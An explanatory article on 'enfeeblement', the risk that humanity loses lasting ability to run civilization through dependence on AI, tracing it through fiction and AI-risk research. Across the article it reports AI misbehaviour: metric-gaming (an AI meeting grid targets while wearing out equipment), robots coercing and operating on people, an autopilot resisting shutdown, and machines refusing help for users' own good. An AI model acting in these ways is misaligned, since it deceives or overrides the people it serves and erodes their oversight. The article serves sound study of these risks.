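# Enfeeblement: Could Humanity Become Permanently Dependent on AI?

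## What is enfeeblement, and how is it supposed to become an existential risk?

Enfeeblement is a scenario from research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, people hand so much work and judgment to AI systems that humanity permanently loses the ability to run its own civilization. Suppose, for example, that AI systems run a national power grid. They balance supply against demand, schedule repairs, order parts and design new substations, all better than human engineers ever did. The engineers retire, and universities close courses that no employer wants. Sixty years later, electricity is cheap and reliable, but no living person could restart the grid after a blackout or judge whether the AI systems maintain it well. In the full scenario, the same happens with water, farming, medicine, chip-making and government in every country.

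Enfeeblement is a lasting loss, across humanity, of the ability to understand, steer or sustain civilization, caused by dependence on machines. A war that killed most of the world's engineers would also destroy know-how, but it would not be enfeeblement, because the cause would be different. Researchers' wordings differ somewhat. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement as one of eight speculative hazards from advanced AI.

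### Three abilities, and the line between use and dependence

Understanding a power grid means knowing why it works and being able to tell when it is close to failure. Steering it means deciding what it is for (who gets power in a shortage, whether to build reactors or solar farms) and having those decisions take effect. Sustaining it means keeping it running by repairing it, replacing what wears out, and restarting it after a collapse.

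People can have one of these abilities without the others. A parliament might keep the legal right to set energy policy while machines produce all of its options and the forecasts of what each would do. If nobody can check the machines' work, the members still choose but hardly know what they are choosing. Historians of technology might understand in outline how a grid works but be unable to build a transformer.

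All three belong to groups more than to individuals. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) notes in *The Precipice* that a single human alone in the wilderness would be nothing exceptional. He argues that humans became powerful by cooperating, first within a band and then across generations, as people learned from their ancestors, added small improvements and taught their children. Without that inheritance, he says, people could not have made even a crude iron shovel. A dentist who cannot repair a transformer is therefore no sign of enfeeblement, because somebody else can repair it and is training a successor. Enfeeblement would begin when there was no such person.

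People depend on a system, in the sense that matters here, when they need it because no workable alternative is left. A navigator who follows a satellite signal but can still fix a position by the stars uses the satellites without depending on them. The navigator would depend on them if the skill had died out and nobody printed the navigation tables. A workable alternative must be usable when it is needed, so a manual in an archive doesn't qualify for a hospital with four hours of battery power.

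Dependence by itself is ordinary and often harmless. Large cities have depended on electricity for generations, and they are protected because people know how to repair the grid. AI could differ from earlier technology because the knowledge needed to repair it might end up in the AI systems themselves rather than with people.

### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal outcome need not be fatal. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence.

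A later definition, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers threats of the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. In plain terms, an existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future.

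Bostrom and Ord both deliberately count some outcomes in which everyone survives as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 scheme includes "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity can never develop much further. Ord lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, explains that extinction alone is too narrow a definition because analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that don't involve it. Her examples are a war or pandemic that leaves a remnant at subsistence level forever, a permanent world dictatorship, and climate damage so severe that Earth can support far fewer people from then on.

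The definitions of existential catastrophe could include enfeeblement without misery, but they were mostly written with grimmer outcomes in mind. Greaves's examples all involve far fewer people or far worse lives, and the dystopia in Ord's list has "little or no value".

The definitions also require the damage to be permanent. Bostrom classes even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it passes, and Ord excludes new dark ages for the same reason, terrible as they would be. If people forgot how to run their civilization and took two hard centuries to relearn it, they would suffer enormously, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

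The other is the meaning of "humanity". Bostrom uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life in general. Ord also uses it broadly. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for Convergence Analysis, quotes his remark that the term should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. If conscious AI systems built a splendid civilization that biological humans could watch but not understand, the potential of "humanity" might be largely intact on these definitions. Anyone who calls that outcome an existential catastrophe has to argue either that the machines are not the right kind of successors or that what happens to human beings counts separately.

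### The argument in five premises

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself. The argument that delegation could end in existential catastrophe is as follows.

1. People delegate more and more of their work and judgment to AI.
2. Abilities that people stop practising decay, and one generation no longer passes them on to the next.
3. The loss resists reversal.
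4. The loss extends to all of humanity.
5. The resulting state destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, while premise 5 rests largely on values. The first four concern what people, firms, schools and states will do and what happens to unused skills, so history, experiments and models can provide evidence for or against them.

The first premise can hold even if AI isn't hostile and the public isn't foolish. Hendrycks and Mazeika suppose that organizations give up control to AI voluntarily, to keep up with a faster world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, adds that each act of delegation can look rational on its own. For example, a grid operator who hands fault diagnosis to an AI that is better at it makes the right decision for that grid at that time.

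Premise 2 reverses Ord's account of human progress, in which knowledge accumulates because each generation teaches the next. If that is right, a generation with no reason to learn can interrupt this process. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that people whom AI had made economically irrelevant could have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills. Written records would survive, so the premise requires people to lose abilities that they cannot readily recover from books, recordings or the machines themselves.

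The argument depends heavily on premise 3, because permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a severe but temporary one. The test is whether society could reverse the loss in practice, with the people, knowledge and time available, regardless of any formal right to do so. Grey and Segerie write that society may dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that reversal becomes "practically impossible", but they present this as a possibility and do not measure where that point might lie. Bostrom observes that one might expect even a civilization destroyed by nuclear war to rebuild eventually, so a plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur. A plausible story of permanent enfeeblement must explain this too.

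It can also be hard to know whether an existential catastrophe has happened. Greaves considers a totalitarian takeover that looks permanent at the time. If an existential catastrophe is defined as an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, observers shortly after the takeover cannot be sure they have witnessed one, because the regime may still fall. Partly for that reason, she explores definitions based on expected value, which depend on how the prospects look when the event happens. People living through enfeeblement could likewise judge recovery unlikely, but they could not be sure it would never come.

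Premise 4 matters because one country that kept its engineers, or one community with the knowledge and the will to teach others, might be enough to make the loss temporary. The premise therefore requires either that everyone becomes dependent on AI or that those who don't are too few, too poor or too narrowly skilled to restore what the rest have lost.

How far premise 5 depends on values varies with the outcome. Bostrom divides existential risks into classes, some of which he says have purely descriptive criteria. One of these is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If a dependent humanity and its machines stopped advancing, the outcome would fall into that class whether or not anybody minded. But if the machines carried on to technological maturity with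 human beings as passengers, the outcome would count as existential only as a "flawed realization", a mature civilization that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Whether it is dismal is a moral judgment, so critics can accept every empirical claim in the argument and still reject the conclusion.

The argument needs all five premises, so doubts about them compound. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Even a low probability would still be a risk, and Bostrom argues that a small probability of existential catastrophe can matter a great deal in practice when the whole future is at stake.

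### Three ways the loss could do harm

The argument so far leaves open what goes wrong. There are three possibilities, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

In the first, a solar storm, a war, a cyberattack or a shortage of some crucial part stops the AI systems that run the grid, and nobody can run it without them. A local failure would be survivable because machines elsewhere could make the repairs. The danger is a failure wide enough to disable those machines too. Even then, the result might fall short of existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and a global breakdown could kill on that scale and still leave survivors who rebuild. Few people would dispute that a collapse without recovery would be bad, so the disagreement here is almost entirely about premise 3.

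In the second, the machines keep running but go wrong, and nobody can tell or nobody can correct them. For example, an AI told to minimize the grid's costs and outages might meet both targets for twenty years by wearing out equipment that will later fail all at once. Every indicator would look excellent until then. The underlying fault is that the system pursues an easily measured stand-in for what people want, which Hendrycks and Mazeika treat as a separate hazard called "proxy misspecification". Enfeeblement would remove the people who might have caught it. Grey and Segerie warn that humans could lose the ability to recognize when an AI system's recommendations are inappropriate. Even if a government knew that the system was faulty, it might be unable to switch it off without blacking out the country.

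In both of these cases the original harm comes from something else, and enfeeblement makes it worse or irrecoverable. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a rough formula from risk analysis that shows how:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, so the formula shouldn't be used to compute a number. The last term has been applied to losing control of a powerful AI system, when the ability to cope may be zero. It applies equally well to enfeeblement. A storm whose damage a skilled society could repair in a week could destroy the cities of a helpless one.

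In the third case, the machines are reliable, do what people want, and keep running for the foreseeable future. If this is a catastrophe, the loss of ability is itself the harm. The case is hard to fit into the existing scales of severity. Bostrom describes the severity of an existential risk as death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life", and a well-fed, well-entertained population would not obviously qualify. Greaves, however, allows that a sufficiently large loss of some value other than welfare could count in principle. Bostrom also gives a reason the case might count. He argues that humanity may not yet know what a good future would contain, and so has strong reason to preserve its ability to recognize value and steer towards it. If humanity lost that ability and its idea of a good life was mistaken, it could not correct its course and might never discover the mistake.

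## Where did the idea come from?

Novelists and essayists introduced the argument's five premises piecemeal over about 140 years, beginning with a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. No writer before 2000 set out all five together.

### Butler and the machines that people cannot give up

The English writer Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, his first published response was a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory. In June 1863, he followed it with *Darwin Among the Machines*, published under the name Cellarius in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals. He wrote that people were building their own successors and would one day be to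 machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need human servants, so people would probably be better off domesticated than wild. He nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he wrote, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done".

This is an early version of the premise that the loss is hard to reverse, and Butler offered it half as a joke. It is also a weak proof, because nobody in 1863 could have abolished the plough either, yet farmers understood ploughs and could make new ones. Butler's letter describes no loss of ability. His humans may be servants, but they have the skill to feed the machines, repair them and build new ones, a job he expected humans to keep forever.

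Butler later recalled in a preface that that letter was the first piece he wrote of what became his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that has banned most of its machinery, and he translates the treatise that led to the ban, "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author asks readers to imagine that every machine vanished at once, including knives and clothes, and that people also lost all knowledge of mechanics. He reckons that all but a few wretched stragglers would die within six weeks. The letter had demanded the destruction of all machines, but the treatise concludes that people should destroy only those they can do without.

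In Butler's thought experiment, people lose both their machines and their knowledge, but he doesn't explain why they would lose the knowledge. He comes closer to an explanation with a second Erewhonian author, who defends machines as extra limbs. This author's one serious fear is that an easier life would let the human body degenerate.

The history of Erewhon counts against the idea that dependence on machines must be permanent. After the treatise appeared, a civil war killed about half the population. The victors destroyed all machinery less than 271 years old, wrecked the engineers' workshops and burned the books on mechanics. The country recovered, and the traveller finds its people healthy and prosperous. Some three centuries after the revolution, curious antiquarians began to collect the surviving fragments. They regained much of the lost knowledge and worked out what the old machines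 had been for, but had no intention of using them.

### Wells and the Eloi

H. G. Wells gave a cause for the loss of ability in *The Time Machine* (1895). His Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, pretty descendants of humanity who live on fruit among ruined palaces. They tire of teaching him their language after a few minutes, and they have forgotten how to make fire. The Traveller reasons that strength and intelligence arise from danger and need, so they faded once people had made life safe and no longer needed them.

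He also explores a derelict museum where the books have rotted to rags. The Eloi have no interest in relearning from written records, and they could not relearn much from them anyway.

The Eloi's condition differs in two ways from what AI researchers now call enfeeblement. First, the Eloi depend on the Morlocks, other descendants of humanity who tend machinery underground and eat the Eloi. Second, the Eloi's decline is biological. Inherited weakness might be harder to reverse than forgetting, but it takes far longer to develop. The modern argument doesn't require biological decline, because a skill can disappear within a lifetime if nobody teaches it.

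### Forster's Machine

The English novelist E. M. Forster brought most of the argument together in a short story, *The Machine Stops* (1909), which he later described as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early visions of heaven. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and others have since cited it as a warning.

Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a six-sided cell. *The Horror of Direct Experience* (2020), an essay on the story, attributes this isolation to technological progress and environmental necessity. Vashti, the main character, has a face "as white as a fungus" and rarely leaves her armchair. She presses buttons to get food, music, clothes, baths and literature. She knows several thousand people through the Machine and lectures to them on the history of music. When she feels ill, medical equipment drops from the ceiling and treats her. She owns one book, the manual that explains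 which button to press.

Vashti does not feel deprived, and in a sense she works hard. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) points out that delivering a bad lecture is enough to make her long for euthanasia. But she cannot bear contact with the world. When her son Kuno asks her to visit him, she opens her door, sees the tunnel outside, and retreats from what Forster calls "the terrors of direct experience".

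Her whole society has turned this fear into a theory of knowledge. A famous lecturer tells his audience to avoid first-hand ideas and to prefer those that have passed through as many minds as possible. He says a student of the French Revolution should study a long chain of commentators, each discussing the one before, because direct observation would disturb the result. People in this society are highly educated by their own standards, and they produce and exchange many ideas, but nobody checks any of them against the world.

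The Machine has human engineers, so Forster also has to explain why they cannot save it. Each year they know their own duties better but understand less of their neighbours'. The people who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left complete written directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but nobody can put the portions together. Forster thus answers the obvious objection that books would preserve the knowledge, which would otherwise undermine the second premise.

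Kuno tries to recover some of what people have lost. He walks up and down the railway platform outside his cell until he regains a sense of distance, then builds enough strength to climb an old ventilation shaft to the surface. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, drags him back. The authorities threaten him with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface and, they assume, death. Later they abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface. Most people approve, and many begin to worship the Machine openly. The main obstacle to relearning in this society is that hardly anyone values the old abilities.

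The Machine breaks down gradually. Vashti first notices a gasping sound in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to deal with it. The sound continues, and after a while she hears it as part of the tune. Then the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater begins to smell. People protest at each fault, then get used to it. When the beds stop appearing at night, the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. People sympathise and agree to wait. The light dims, the air grows foul, and one day the communication system fails everywhere at once. The silence alone kills thousands of people, who have never lived without the Machine's hum.

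In Forster's story, people might have had time to act while the Machine's faults were small, but they spent that time adjusting to them. Every repair depended on the Machine's own repair system, so once that failed, people had nothing else to fall back on.

The ending, however, probably does not meet the definitions of existential catastrophe. Kuno, dying beside his mother, Vashti, tells her that he has met people living in hiding on the surface. Vashti expects some fool to restart the Machine, but Kuno is certain that humanity has learned its lesson. Forster leaves these survivors to rebuild, so the loss does not extend to everyone and need not be permanent. They can evidently feed themselves, but nothing in the story shows that they could smelt iron or treat an infection. If they could not, and their descendants never learned, the outcome would count as an existential catastrophe after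 all.

### Later stories disagree about recovery

In "Twilight" (1934), a story by John W. Campbell, later an influential American science fiction editor, a time traveller goes seven million years into the future and finds machines that maintain themselves so well that they still run whole cities where nobody lives. The few remaining people are gentle and melancholy. They don't understand the machines and have lost the curiosity that might lead them to find out. Because the machines never break, they have no need to learn how they work. Before he leaves, the traveller orders the machines to build a new machine with the curiosity humans have lost. Campbell gives up on human recovery but keeps some hope for civilization. How comforting that is depends on whether the machines count as humanity's heirs.

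The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are directed to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm, with protection taking priority. They stop people from driving, handling sharp tools or doing dangerous research, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy to make them content. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. People lose control while they still have all their skills. Enfeeblement would follow within a generation or two, when nobody living had ever been allowed to practise those skills. The story illustrates well how machines could stop people from reversing their dependence, but it doesn't show people drifting into dependence through disuse.

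Isaac Asimov took the opposite view of recovery in "The Feeling of Power" (1958). Computers have done all calculation for so long that nobody knows a person can multiply two numbers. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician who rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby, studies how they work and learns to imitate their steps on paper. Officials suspect a trick until his answers match the computer's. The military then launches a large research programme, because a human pilot who can calculate is cheaper to put in a missile than a computer. Aub is horrified by this use of his discovery and kills himself.

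Asimov's story is a counterexample to the third premise, at least for arithmetic, which one curious person recovers from old machines without a teacher. But arithmetic is unusually easy to recover. It needs only a pencil, it fits on a few pages, and a computer can check every answer. Someone trying to rediscover how to make computer chips would need ultra-pure materials, precision equipment and many other specialists.

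In Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, humans recover from dependence on machines. They have spent seven centuries aboard a luxury spaceship where robots do all the work, and have grown so heavy and weak that they travel in floating chairs. When a robot brings back a living plant from Earth, the captain starts asking the ship's computer about soil, farming and dancing, and becomes determined to go home. The autopilot resists, so he struggles to his feet and switches it off. The closing credits show people and robots learning to farm, fish and build together. Stanton gives them favorable conditions: the archives are intact, most of the robots are friendly, the off switch works, and plants can grow on Earth again.

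All of these authors accept that unused abilities fade, but they disagree about what will be left when people need those abilities again. In Asimov's story, a working example survives, along with someone curious enough to study it. Forster's has people who never joined the system, and Stanton's has good records and helpful machines to explain them. In "Twilight" the same resources would be useless because nobody wants to learn, and Williamson's robots would confiscate the tools. Anyone who argues that dependence would be permanent therefore has to explain why motive, teachers, records and freedom to act would not all be present together anywhere for a very long time.

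Writers also disagree about how bad dependence is. Campbell writes about it with grief and Butler with mockery. Iain M. Banks's much later Culture novels present life among vastly superior machines as close to utopia.

### Systems that nobody can withdraw

By the 1970s, writers could examine real computers instead of imagined ones. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that modern society had not needed computers to survive the years after the Second World War. In his account, governments and companies adopted them anyway and reorganized their work around them, until nobody could remove the computers without wrecking the institutions that used them.

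Suppose a bank replaces a hundred clerks with a computer, and the lower cost of processing lets it handle fifty times as many transactions. Ten years later, the bank could not go back to using the hundred clerks, even if they all remembered the job perfectly. It has become dependent on the computer because its workload has grown.

Weizenbaum also worried about programs that no one understood, because many programmers had built them up over years and some had since left. A substantial change might break such a program beyond repair, so its owners preferred to keep the old rules and add to them. Weizenbaum had seen two of Forster's themes, divided knowledge and dependence on the system, in ordinary organizations of his day. He did not claim that humanity as a whole was about to lose its abilities permanently.

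The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. The car, for example, needs roads, refineries, mechanics and traffic law, and towns then spread out on the assumption that everyone can drive. Winner also described how people can adjust their goals to fit the means they already have, which he called "reverse adaptation". They may then stop wanting alternatives to a technology as well as losing access to them.

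Winner proposed a way to find out how deep dependence goes. People could deliberately disconnect selected technologies for a time and see which needs and skills those technologies had hidden. He called this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, though its purpose was knowledge rather than destruction. The proposal assumes that people can still disconnect at least some systems without disaster.

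The argument reached many technical readers through a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he mailed or planted between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he promised to stop the killing if a major newspaper printed his manifesto against industrial society, and *The Washington Post* published it.

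The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, did not know who had written the passage when he came across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He quoted it at length in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. Joy condemned the murders, and one of the bombs had badly injured his friend David Gelernter, also a computer scientist. He still thought the reasoning needed an answer.

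Kaczynski expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. He does not suppose that machines will seize power or that people will knowingly surrender it. Meanwhile society becomes more complex, until humans can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then people will be so dependent on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He also considers a future in which humans stay in control, and fears that a small elite would then command the most important machines.

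The passage connects the first premise to the third more directly than any earlier work, because the good results that encourage people to delegate also produce the complexity that prevents them from going back. It hardly uses the second premise. People in Kaczynski's scenario could be as capable as their grandparents and still fail, because the task has become too complex for them. If so, reteaching the old skills would not be enough, and society would first have to simplify its systems.

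Kaczynski's word "suicide" also applies only to a sudden shutdown. A country that would starve if it switched off every machine tonight might be able to phase them out over fifty years while rebuilding alternatives. He does not explain in the passage why a slow withdrawal would fail. Joy did not pursue the question either, because he was more concerned about technologies that could copy themselves and spread out of control.

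### What fiction can and cannot show

A story can show that a chain of events is coherent. In Forster's story, humanity ends up helpless without being stupid. The engineers each learn their own jobs well, and the citizens have sensible reasons to wait for repairs. The story also exposes assumptions that a short argument can hide, such as that someone outside the system will be able to fix it.

The story cannot show that such a future is likely, because Forster chose the conditions. He put almost everyone under one Machine with a single repair system. If he had given one continent a separate Machine, its engineers might have rescued the rest. Stanton also chose his conditions, and his happy ending is as coherent as Forster's disaster. Vivid detail can make either future feel more probable, even though each added detail is another thing that has to come true.

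In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Traveller first explains the Eloi as the descendants of a peaceful humanity that had conquered nature. This simple theory fits everything he has seen until he discovers the Morlocks. He then replaces it, but warns his listeners that his new explanation may also be wrong.

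## How do AI-risk researchers define and classify enfeeblement?

AI-risk researchers use the word "enfeeblement" for several losses. Some mean lost know-how, while others mean weaker bodies and minds, lost self-government, lost autonomy, or a fading capacity to care about anything. A population could suffer one of these without the others. For example, people might let machines make every important choice while still having skilled engineers, or they might lose their engineering know-how but still care deeply about music.

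### A trillion years of learning

Much of the recent discussion goes back to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In an interview about the book with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Russell estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings. That is about ten years of learning for each of the roughly hundred billion people ever born.

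Russell argues that people have had to learn so much because otherwise "things completely fall apart". Societies therefore reward learning with grades, honours and Nobel prizes. He considers the objection that these rewards come from the ideals of the Enlightenment, but thinks they exist mostly because learning is useful. He suspects that once machines do the useful work, this system could decay very rapidly unless people act to prevent it.

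Russell concludes that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture rather than human nature. He gives the example of children who survive alone in the wild. They pick up some survival skills, but they don't speak, write poetry or study physics.

The example shows that children cannot learn much alone. It is weaker evidence about children who grow up among talking adults, books and machines that can teach them, but who don't need a job. Chess is more encouraging, because millions of people still study it although computers play far better than any human. But they study it for fun, and few people would learn to maintain a sewage works for fun.

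Russell's figure of a trillion person-years is a running total for all of history, and most of it went to teaching each generation what the previous one already knew. Eight billion people who each spend ten years learning use 80 billion person-years, less than a tenth of the total, to pass knowledge on to one more generation. The figure therefore supports Russell's claim that maintaining knowledge takes a great deal of effort, but it does not measure how long relearning would take.

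He worries that humanity could lose its purpose as well as its know-how. In the interview, he discusses Forster's story and calls such a future a disaster, as nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable biosphere would be. His judgment would hold even if the machines never broke down.

### Machines that decline to help

Russell's remedy is partly cultural. People would need to value autonomy and skill enough to make the effort to learn when nothing forces them to. He poses this mostly as an open question about how to raise and educate children.

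The other part is technical. Russell wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He argues that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help. It might tell people to tie their own shoelaces, as parents eventually tell a child.

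In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) acknowledges a weakness in this plan. Because people are short-sighted and find exertion tiring, they may build machines that are a little more helpful than the machines would otherwise choose to be, which he describes as a slope that is "very slippery indeed".

Changing preferences make the problem harder. Elsewhere in the essay, Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person they will have become by 2035. With enfeeblement, the gap could be several generations. People who have never tied a shoelace may sincerely prefer not to learn, and a machine that studies their behaviour will see them ask for help every morning. To refuse, the machine would have to give weight to what their ancestors wanted, or to what they would want if they knew better. It would then be deciding how capable human beings ought to be. The comparison with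 parents is also limited, because parents withdraw their help to prepare a child for life without them, while these machines would always be available.

Russell models the relationship between a human and a robot mathematically as an "assistance game", in which the human knows what counts as a good outcome and the robot must work towards it without knowing exactly what it is. He reports that even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of actions open to that person. But actions that expand people's options can still weaken their abilities. A lift, for example, lets people reach more floors, but those who always take it get worse at climbing stairs.

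### Weaker people or a weaker society?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes enfeeblement in a formal classification of risks. The first tier lists five ways people might release AI that is harmful to humanity and too powerful to stop. The second tier lists four hazardous social conditions, including human enfeeblement ("Type 2c"), in which people become physically or mentally weaker because of "assistance or interference from AI systems". Because the definition includes interference, it covers more than losses caused by delegation. An addictive video feed that shortened its viewers' attention spans would count, even if they had never handed a task to an AI.

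Critch and Krueger think such weakening would seriously threaten the value of human society, but in their scheme it threatens survival only indirectly. Weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, such as nuclear weapons. They might also fail to recognize how powerful or harmful a new AI system was, release one by accident, or let one emerge from the combined work of many organizations with nobody in charge. These AI failures are four of the five routes in the scheme's first tier, and the fifth is deliberate release.

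Some AI-risk researchers restrict their subject to human extinction, partly because people can agree that it would be bad. They exclude Bostrom's categories of permanent stagnation and flawed realization to avoid a debate about which futures count as disappointing. Under their definition, it would therefore not be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived in comfort but could run nothing for itself.

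To catch enfeeblement early, Critch and Krueger propose that societies track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. They add that most research on how the internet and other media affect health had been observational rather than experimental, so it was hard to derive clear policies from it.

Their proposed measures could miss the loss that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, in which know-how erodes as people delegate increasingly important functions, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends completely on machines. A country could do well on every test of literacy and memory and still have nobody who could restart its power grid. Its average scores could also fall while a few thousand well-trained engineers kept the grid safe.

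Hendrycks and Mazeika also combine processes that Critch and Krueger keep separate. Critch and Krueger treat the loss of economic power as its own condition, "economic displacement", and mention AI that is too deeply embedded in food distribution to switch off only as an example of why today's safety methods might fail later. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a single process in which organizations hand over control to keep up, displaced workers struggle to re-enter automated industries, and people lose their reasons to learn. This explains how enfeeblement might happen but makes evidence harder to interpret, because mass unemployment would support the part about displacement without showing that any know-how had disappeared.

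Hendrycks and Mazeika call enfeeblement a "hazard", which they define as a source of danger with the potential to harm. The other seven items on their list are weaponization, eroded epistemics (a decline in rationality caused by misinformation or manipulation), proxy misspecification, value lock-in, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking. They present all eight as contributors to existential risk, but that does not necessarily mean they consider an enfeebled society an existential catastrophe in itself. They say people in such a society would flourish less and have less control over the future. Like Grey and Segerie, they compare it to the society in *WALL-E*, although the humans in that film recover.

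*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more recent account in which enfeeblement does not require anyone to become weaker. It describes an organization that keeps its legal authority over an AI system and its physical access to the off switch, but has no workable alternative to the system. The test is again whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. A hospital could find out by running on its backup procedures for one weekend a year, which would show whether they work and which staff still know them. The analysis recommends tested backup procedures, independent fallback systems and retained human expertise, and does not treat loss of control as inevitable.

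### Does the AI have to go wrong?

Enfeeblement could occur even if every AI system did what its users wanted. Critch and Krueger warn that AI systems that serve their individual users well might take over so many tasks that human abilities waste away. Enfeeblement is therefore hard to place in schemes that sort AI risks by cause.

Russell discusses enfeeblement under misuse. He notes that misuse "is not limited to evil masterminds", because ordinary people can also misuse AI by designing it to be too helpful. Grey and Segerie reserve "misuse" for deliberate harm and class enfeeblement as a systemic risk, one that arises from how AI systems interact with markets, governments and other institutions. They compare such risks to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many banks' individually reasonable choices together threatened the whole financial system.

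The choice of category affects which remedies look promising. If the problem is misuse, better design might solve it. If it is systemic, the remedy would have to apply to competing companies alike, because a company that built a machine to turn users down for their own good would probably lose customers to one that didn't. The systemic label fits Russell's scenario better, since he blames widespread short-sightedness rather than any particular designer.

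Grey and Segerie also distinguish between decisive and accumulative risks, citing the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), among others. In a decisive failure, a system crosses a threshold and collapses quickly. Their small-scale example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and drove the stock market down by about a trillion dollars within minutes, before people stepped in and restored stability. An accumulative failure builds up through many small changes. Grey and Segerie place enfeeblement in this group, along with the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment and the lock-in of present values.

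The two kinds of failure can occur in sequence, as they do in Forster's story. Grey and Segerie recognize that the weakness behind a sudden collapse builds up beforehand, and enfeeblement could be that weakness. The flash crash stayed small partly because some people still knew how to intervene, and an enfeebled society might have no one who does.

Another scheme, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies AI risks by whether humans or AI systems cause them, whether they emerge before or after deployment, and whether anyone intends them. Enfeeblement would mostly emerge after deployment, and hardly anyone would intend it. But it is hard to say whether humans or AI would cause it, because people choose to delegate and AI makes delegation attractive. According to Grey and Segerie, an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks found that many also did not fit neatly into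 any single category.

Grey and Segerie's account of enfeeblement is the broadest. It includes people who lose their sense of direction because they rely on satellite navigation, and lonely people who withdraw into AI companionship. It also includes people who can no longer appeal to a human official about a loan or a job, and people who trust an AI system more than its abilities justify, for example by taking harmful advice from it during a mental health crisis.

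Misplaced trust of this kind arises when AI is worse than its users believe, whereas people in Russell's scenario stop learning because AI is good enough to do the work. Better AI would reduce the harm from misplaced trust but bring Russell's scenario closer. Cases of people following bad advice from chatbots today are therefore poor evidence that humanity is on its way to losing its know-how.

Grey and Segerie treat the loss of purpose separately from the loss of ability and call it an "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what gives life purpose. In this scenario, people are safe and well off but have nothing meaningful left to do, because AI does everything better. Russell, by contrast, treats lost purpose and lost ability as parts of the same disaster.

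### Autonomy and the capacity to care

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, focuses mainly on autonomy, a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life. He draws on the idea of gradual disempowerment (Kulveit et al., 2025) but imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares people under such an AI to adults whose legal guardians manage their affairs. Because the AI chooses better than they do, deciding for themselves stops making sense. They hand over decisions about food, work and love, and skills such as critical thinking fade as a result. Krook regards the loss of autonomy as an existential harm in its own right.

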